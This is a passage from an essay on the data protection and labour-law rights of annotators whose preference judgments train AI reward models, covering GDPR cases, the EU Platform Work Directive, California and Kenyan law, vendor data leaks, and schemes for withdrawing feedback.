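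The usual alternative is for the developer to rely on its legitimate interests, which means weighing the benefits of the audit against the harm to annotators. Annotators can then object to the processing. Burton notes that people can meaningfully use this right only if they know who will receive their data.

The GDPR protects data about religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation more strictly, so legitimate interests aren't enough to justify processing them. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests in Lithuania, the CJEU held that data revealing such a trait indirectly get the same protection. An auditor who infers identifiable annotators' religion from their choices would need the annotators' explicit consent or another narrow exception. This applies to privacy tests too, so the vendor should recruit volunteers and ensure that no one loses work for refusing.

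### Seeing, correcting and deleting a score

An annotator can ask the developer for a copy of her choices, rationales and scores, as long as these are personal data. The CJEU accepted that an exam candidate, Nowak, could ask to see the examiner's comments but not the exam questions, which suggests that the developer could withhold the prompts and responses. But the court ruled in 2023 that a copy must be intelligible, and her choices would mean little without the prompts and responses, so the developer may have to include some of that text.

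The copy of personal data that an annotator receives under the right of access must not harm other people's rights, and an attribution score can reveal a colleague's choice. A developer could instead send a safer score computed from a model trained with privacy protections. But the right of access covers the data the developer holds, and a substitute might not satisfy it, so rounding the real score would be easier to defend.

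Workers can use access requests to gather evidence. Uber drivers have used them to defend their rights, as Turki (2026) notes in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. The article reports on a European Trade Union Institute study whose authors argue that the Digital Omnibus would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

If an annotator sends her request to an auditor who doesn't have the key, the request will probably fail. Burton observes that such a recipient can't confirm or deny that it has her data, and may have no duty to reply. She needs a contact at the developer or the vendor.

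An annotator has only a narrow right to correct the record. The CJEU said that Nowak could not use this right to fix wrong answers after the exam, because the errors showed what he knew at the time. An annotator who changes her mind about a response is in much the same position. But the court said that a record is inaccurate if the institute mixed up two candidates' scripts, and a vendor that credits one person's items to another's account makes the same mistake. An attribution score is harder to classify. The claim "This annotator caused the length bias" could well be inaccurate if a second training run ranks someone else first. The developer could defend the score more easily if it recorded it as an estimate, along with how much it varied between runs.

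The CJEU reasoned that an institute no longer needs exam scripts in identifiable form once nobody can challenge the result. For annotator feedback, the equivalent deletion date might be when the vendor has paid the annotator and the time for disputes has passed. A developer would argue that it must be able to audit the reward model for as long as the model is in use, which is a reason to keep the feedback items, and perhaps the annotator codes, but not obviously the names.

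Deleting an annotator's items from the dataset doesn't remove their effect on a model already trained on them. The law is unsettled on whether she can demand retraining. According to Opinion 28/2024, regulators who find that a developer processed data unlawfully can order it to erase part of the dataset or, in some circumstances, the whole model.

### Scores that decide who gets work

The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a developer that sends a vendor automatically computed scores for individual annotators may be making such a decision if the vendor drops everyone below a threshold.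 Having a manager sign the list of dropped annotators wouldn't change much. Losing one small project may not be a significant enough effect, but losing a main source of income almost certainly is.

When an automated decision falls under these rules, the annotator can ask how it was made. The CJEU held in 2025 that a company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that giving a complex formula isn't enough. A company explaining influence functions would therefore have to tell the annotator, in words she could follow, which behaviour the auditor tested and which of her choices mattered.

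The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers companies that organise paid work for clients through a website or app and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The work can be entirely online, so an annotation platform that assigns tasks and tracks quality by software fits the definition well. A crowdwork site where researchers recruit survey participants is less certain to qualify, because its operator could argue that it only introduces researchers to participants. The directive applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based.

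The EU Platform Work Directive forbids platforms to use automated systems to infer workers' personal traits, including ethnic origin, migration status, political opinions, religion, disability, health, trade union membership and sexual orientation. The ban applies even if workers consent, and it covers any automated system that supports decisions affecting them. A platform would probably break it by using a model to estimate annotators' politics from their choices in order to balance a panel. The platform could instead ask annotators about their politics directly, subject to the GDPR's rules on sensitive data.

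The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must respond within two weeks.

These rules generally apply to private companies through national law, which member states had to pass by 2 December 2026. The day before the deadline, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). In most member states, annotators still have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

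### California and Kenya

Many annotators work outside the EU for American companies, and the GDPR usually doesn't protect them. It does apply if the developer is established in the EU and uses the data in the course of its activities there, even if the annotators live in Nairobi.

| | EU (GDPR) | California | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors who live in California, if the business is large enough | Employees and contractors |
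| Can an annotator see her score? | Yes, if it is personal data | Probably, since inferences about a person count | Yes, if it is personal data |
| Can she have it deleted? | Sometimes | Probably not | Yes, if it is excessive, irrelevant or unlawfully obtained |
| Decisions made by software alone | Mostly barred if the effects are significant | Notice, access and often an opt-out, from January 2027 | A right to refuse them and to ask for a new decision |

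California's Consumer Privacy Act has covered job applicants, employees and contractors in full since 2023. Its definition of personal information includes inferences a business uses to profile someone's preferences or abilities, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see inferences a company generated internally. A score describing an annotator's habits would probably count as such an inference. But the right to deletion covers only data the business collected from her, not scores it calculated itself.

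New California rules on automated decisions cover hiring, pay, suspension and dismissal. They apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, so a company can avoid them by having someone with real authority review each case. Even then, the reviewer might notice that an annotator's unusual choices were right.

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 resembles the GDPR and can apply to foreign companies that process data about people in Kenya. Its list of sensitive data includes some categories that the GDPR's list omits, such as marital status and family details, which are common topics in annotator surveys.

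A Kenyan annotator's harder problem is enforcing these rights against a foreign company that has never employed her. In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed former content moderators to sue Meta in Kenya, although an outsourcing firm had hired them. The ruling concerned only whether the courts could hear the case, but it suggests that using an outsourcing firm doesn't automatically shield the client.

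In June 2026 the International Labour Conference adopted a convention on platform work that may eventually help, though it binds only countries that ratify it. In *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy*, Privacy International describes the convention and welcomes its provisions on automated systems, but finds some of the wording vague.

### Working for a client two companies away

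Annotators may hesitate to use any of these rights, because the company that holds their data often also decides whether they get more work. In its survey of earlier research, *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes workers who could do little about unfair treatment. Amazon reportedly suspended some Mechanical Turk workers' accounts after they criticised the company, and clients could block workers who gave them feedback. Much of this evidence concerns general crowdwork in the 2010s, so it is a poor guide to what specialist annotators earn today, though the imbalance of power has probably changed less than pay has.

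Outsourcing makes it harder for annotators to request the data held about them. In 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had paid the outsourcing firm Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text, while the Kenyan workers who read it took home less than $2. That work was for a filter rather than a reward model. Under such an arrangement, the developer may never learn an annotator's name, and the annotator may never learn which model she helped to train, or that the developer has scores on her that she could ask for.

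Díaz and colleagues cite research on content moderators whose confidentiality agreements kept them from discussing disturbing material with anyone, even to get support. Such an agreement doesn't cancel an annotator's right of access under the GDPR, but it may well discourage her from comparing scores with colleagues or showing them to a union.

Annotators also work under close monitoring. Timing them and removing those whose work is poor, as Tamber and colleagues did, is a reasonable way to clean a dataset if the checks measure care and not opinion, but the two are easy to confuse. A hypothetical case study by Díaz and colleagues describes a team that picks several tweets it considers unambiguously toxic and screens out everyone who doesn't label them toxic, to exclude people with hateful views. A vendor that used the same kind of check as a routine quality score would be selecting its workers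 by opinion. So would a vendor that dropped the annotators with the largest attribution scores, who are often dissenters.

Tracing might help annotators only where their work was rejected. In one survey that Díaz and colleagues cite, 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid, and some platforms let clients keep and use the work they rejected. If an attribution report showed that rejected items had shaped a reward model, the annotators who labeled them would have evidence that the client had benefited from work it refused to pay for.

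### When annotators' records get out

In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, the vendor that supplied many of HelpSteer3's annotators, had left thousands of pages of project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. One spreadsheet, "Good and Bad Folks", labeled dozens of workers as either "high quality" or suspected of "cheating". Another named almost 1,000 contractors whom the company had banned by mistake. Others listed individual workers' pay and their disputes over it. Scale AI said it was investigating and had turned off public sharing.

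A sharing setting exposed these workers, without any attack on a model. As far as the report shows, none of the files contained attribution scores. But they listed named workers as good or bad, which is very close to what an annotator-level audit would produce, and the mistaken bans show how often such a list can be wrong.

Mercor, which recruits specialists to help train AI models, confirmed a security incident in spring 2026. The incident began with a tampered version of LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects software to language models. A hacking group claimed to have stolen a large amount of Mercor's data. Extortionists have reason to exaggerate, so the claim is weak evidence of what they took. The incident still shows that a vendor can lose control of its records through software someone else wrote.

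### Withdrawing data that nobody can trace

*CrowdWorkSheets*, by Díaz and colleagues, is mainly a list of questions for people who build datasets, including whether annotators can later withdraw their data. They also warn developers who publish demographic information to take extra care not to make annotators identifiable. Both are good advice, but a developer who follows the warning by destroying every link between items and people can no longer find the items that an annotator wants to withdraw.

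The GDPR doesn't require developers to keep annotators' names just to answer requests about their data. If a developer can't tell which records belong to an annotator, most of her rights no longer apply unless she supplies information that identifies them. She might be able to identify a record by a distinctive rationale she remembers writing, but she won't remember 1,470 choices.

In principle, she could keep the link herself. Her browser creates a long random secret, $s$, which stays with her. For item number $i$ it sends the developer a receipt

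$$t_i=h(s,i)$$

where $h$ is a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Each receipt looks random, so the developer can't tell from the receipts that two items came from the same person. To withdraw, she reveals $s$, and the developer recomputes the receipts and deletes the matching items.

An annotator who loses the secret loses the right to withdraw, and revealing it to request deletion links all her items. A vendor could also demand the secret as a condition of work. The receipts achieve nothing if the vendor logs who submitted each item, and neither receipts nor codes can recall downloaded copies of a public dataset.

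Developers have good reasons to object to such a scheme. They need to know which items came from the same person to spot someone who clicks at random, or who runs five accounts and pastes in a chatbot's answers. The strongest reason is deliberate sabotage. If one annotator always prefers whichever response praises a certain company, each choice looks like ordinary disagreement, and the pattern appears only when someone groups 200 of those choices under one code. The damage may surface months later, after the developer has trained a model. Without codes, the only remedy might be to discard all of a vendor's data, including the work of annotators who did nothing wrong.

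An annotator would object that a link between annotators and their labels, kept for fraud checks, can also be used for other purposes. The vendor can use it to find the people who disagree most, a new manager can use it to rank staff, and a thief can take all of it at once. Annotators also have no way to check a promise that nobody will use the scores against them.

The developers' reasons mostly justify keeping codes rather than names. Grouping items by code is enough to detect sabotage or careless work, and somebody needs the name only to act on the evidence. The vendor can check for duplicate accounts and settle disputes before it pays, then destroy the file that connects names to codes. If the risk of sabotage is serious, a separate key holder could instead keep that file until the developer has trained and tested the model. The key holder would release a name only after someone had reviewed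 the items themselves.

Tax and accounting rules usually require the vendor to keep payment records for years, but those records don't have to show which comparisons a person judged. If they list an amount and a date for every item, anyone with the feedback's time stamps could work out who judged each comparison, even after the file linking annotators to comparisons has been destroyed. Recording only monthly totals would avoid this.
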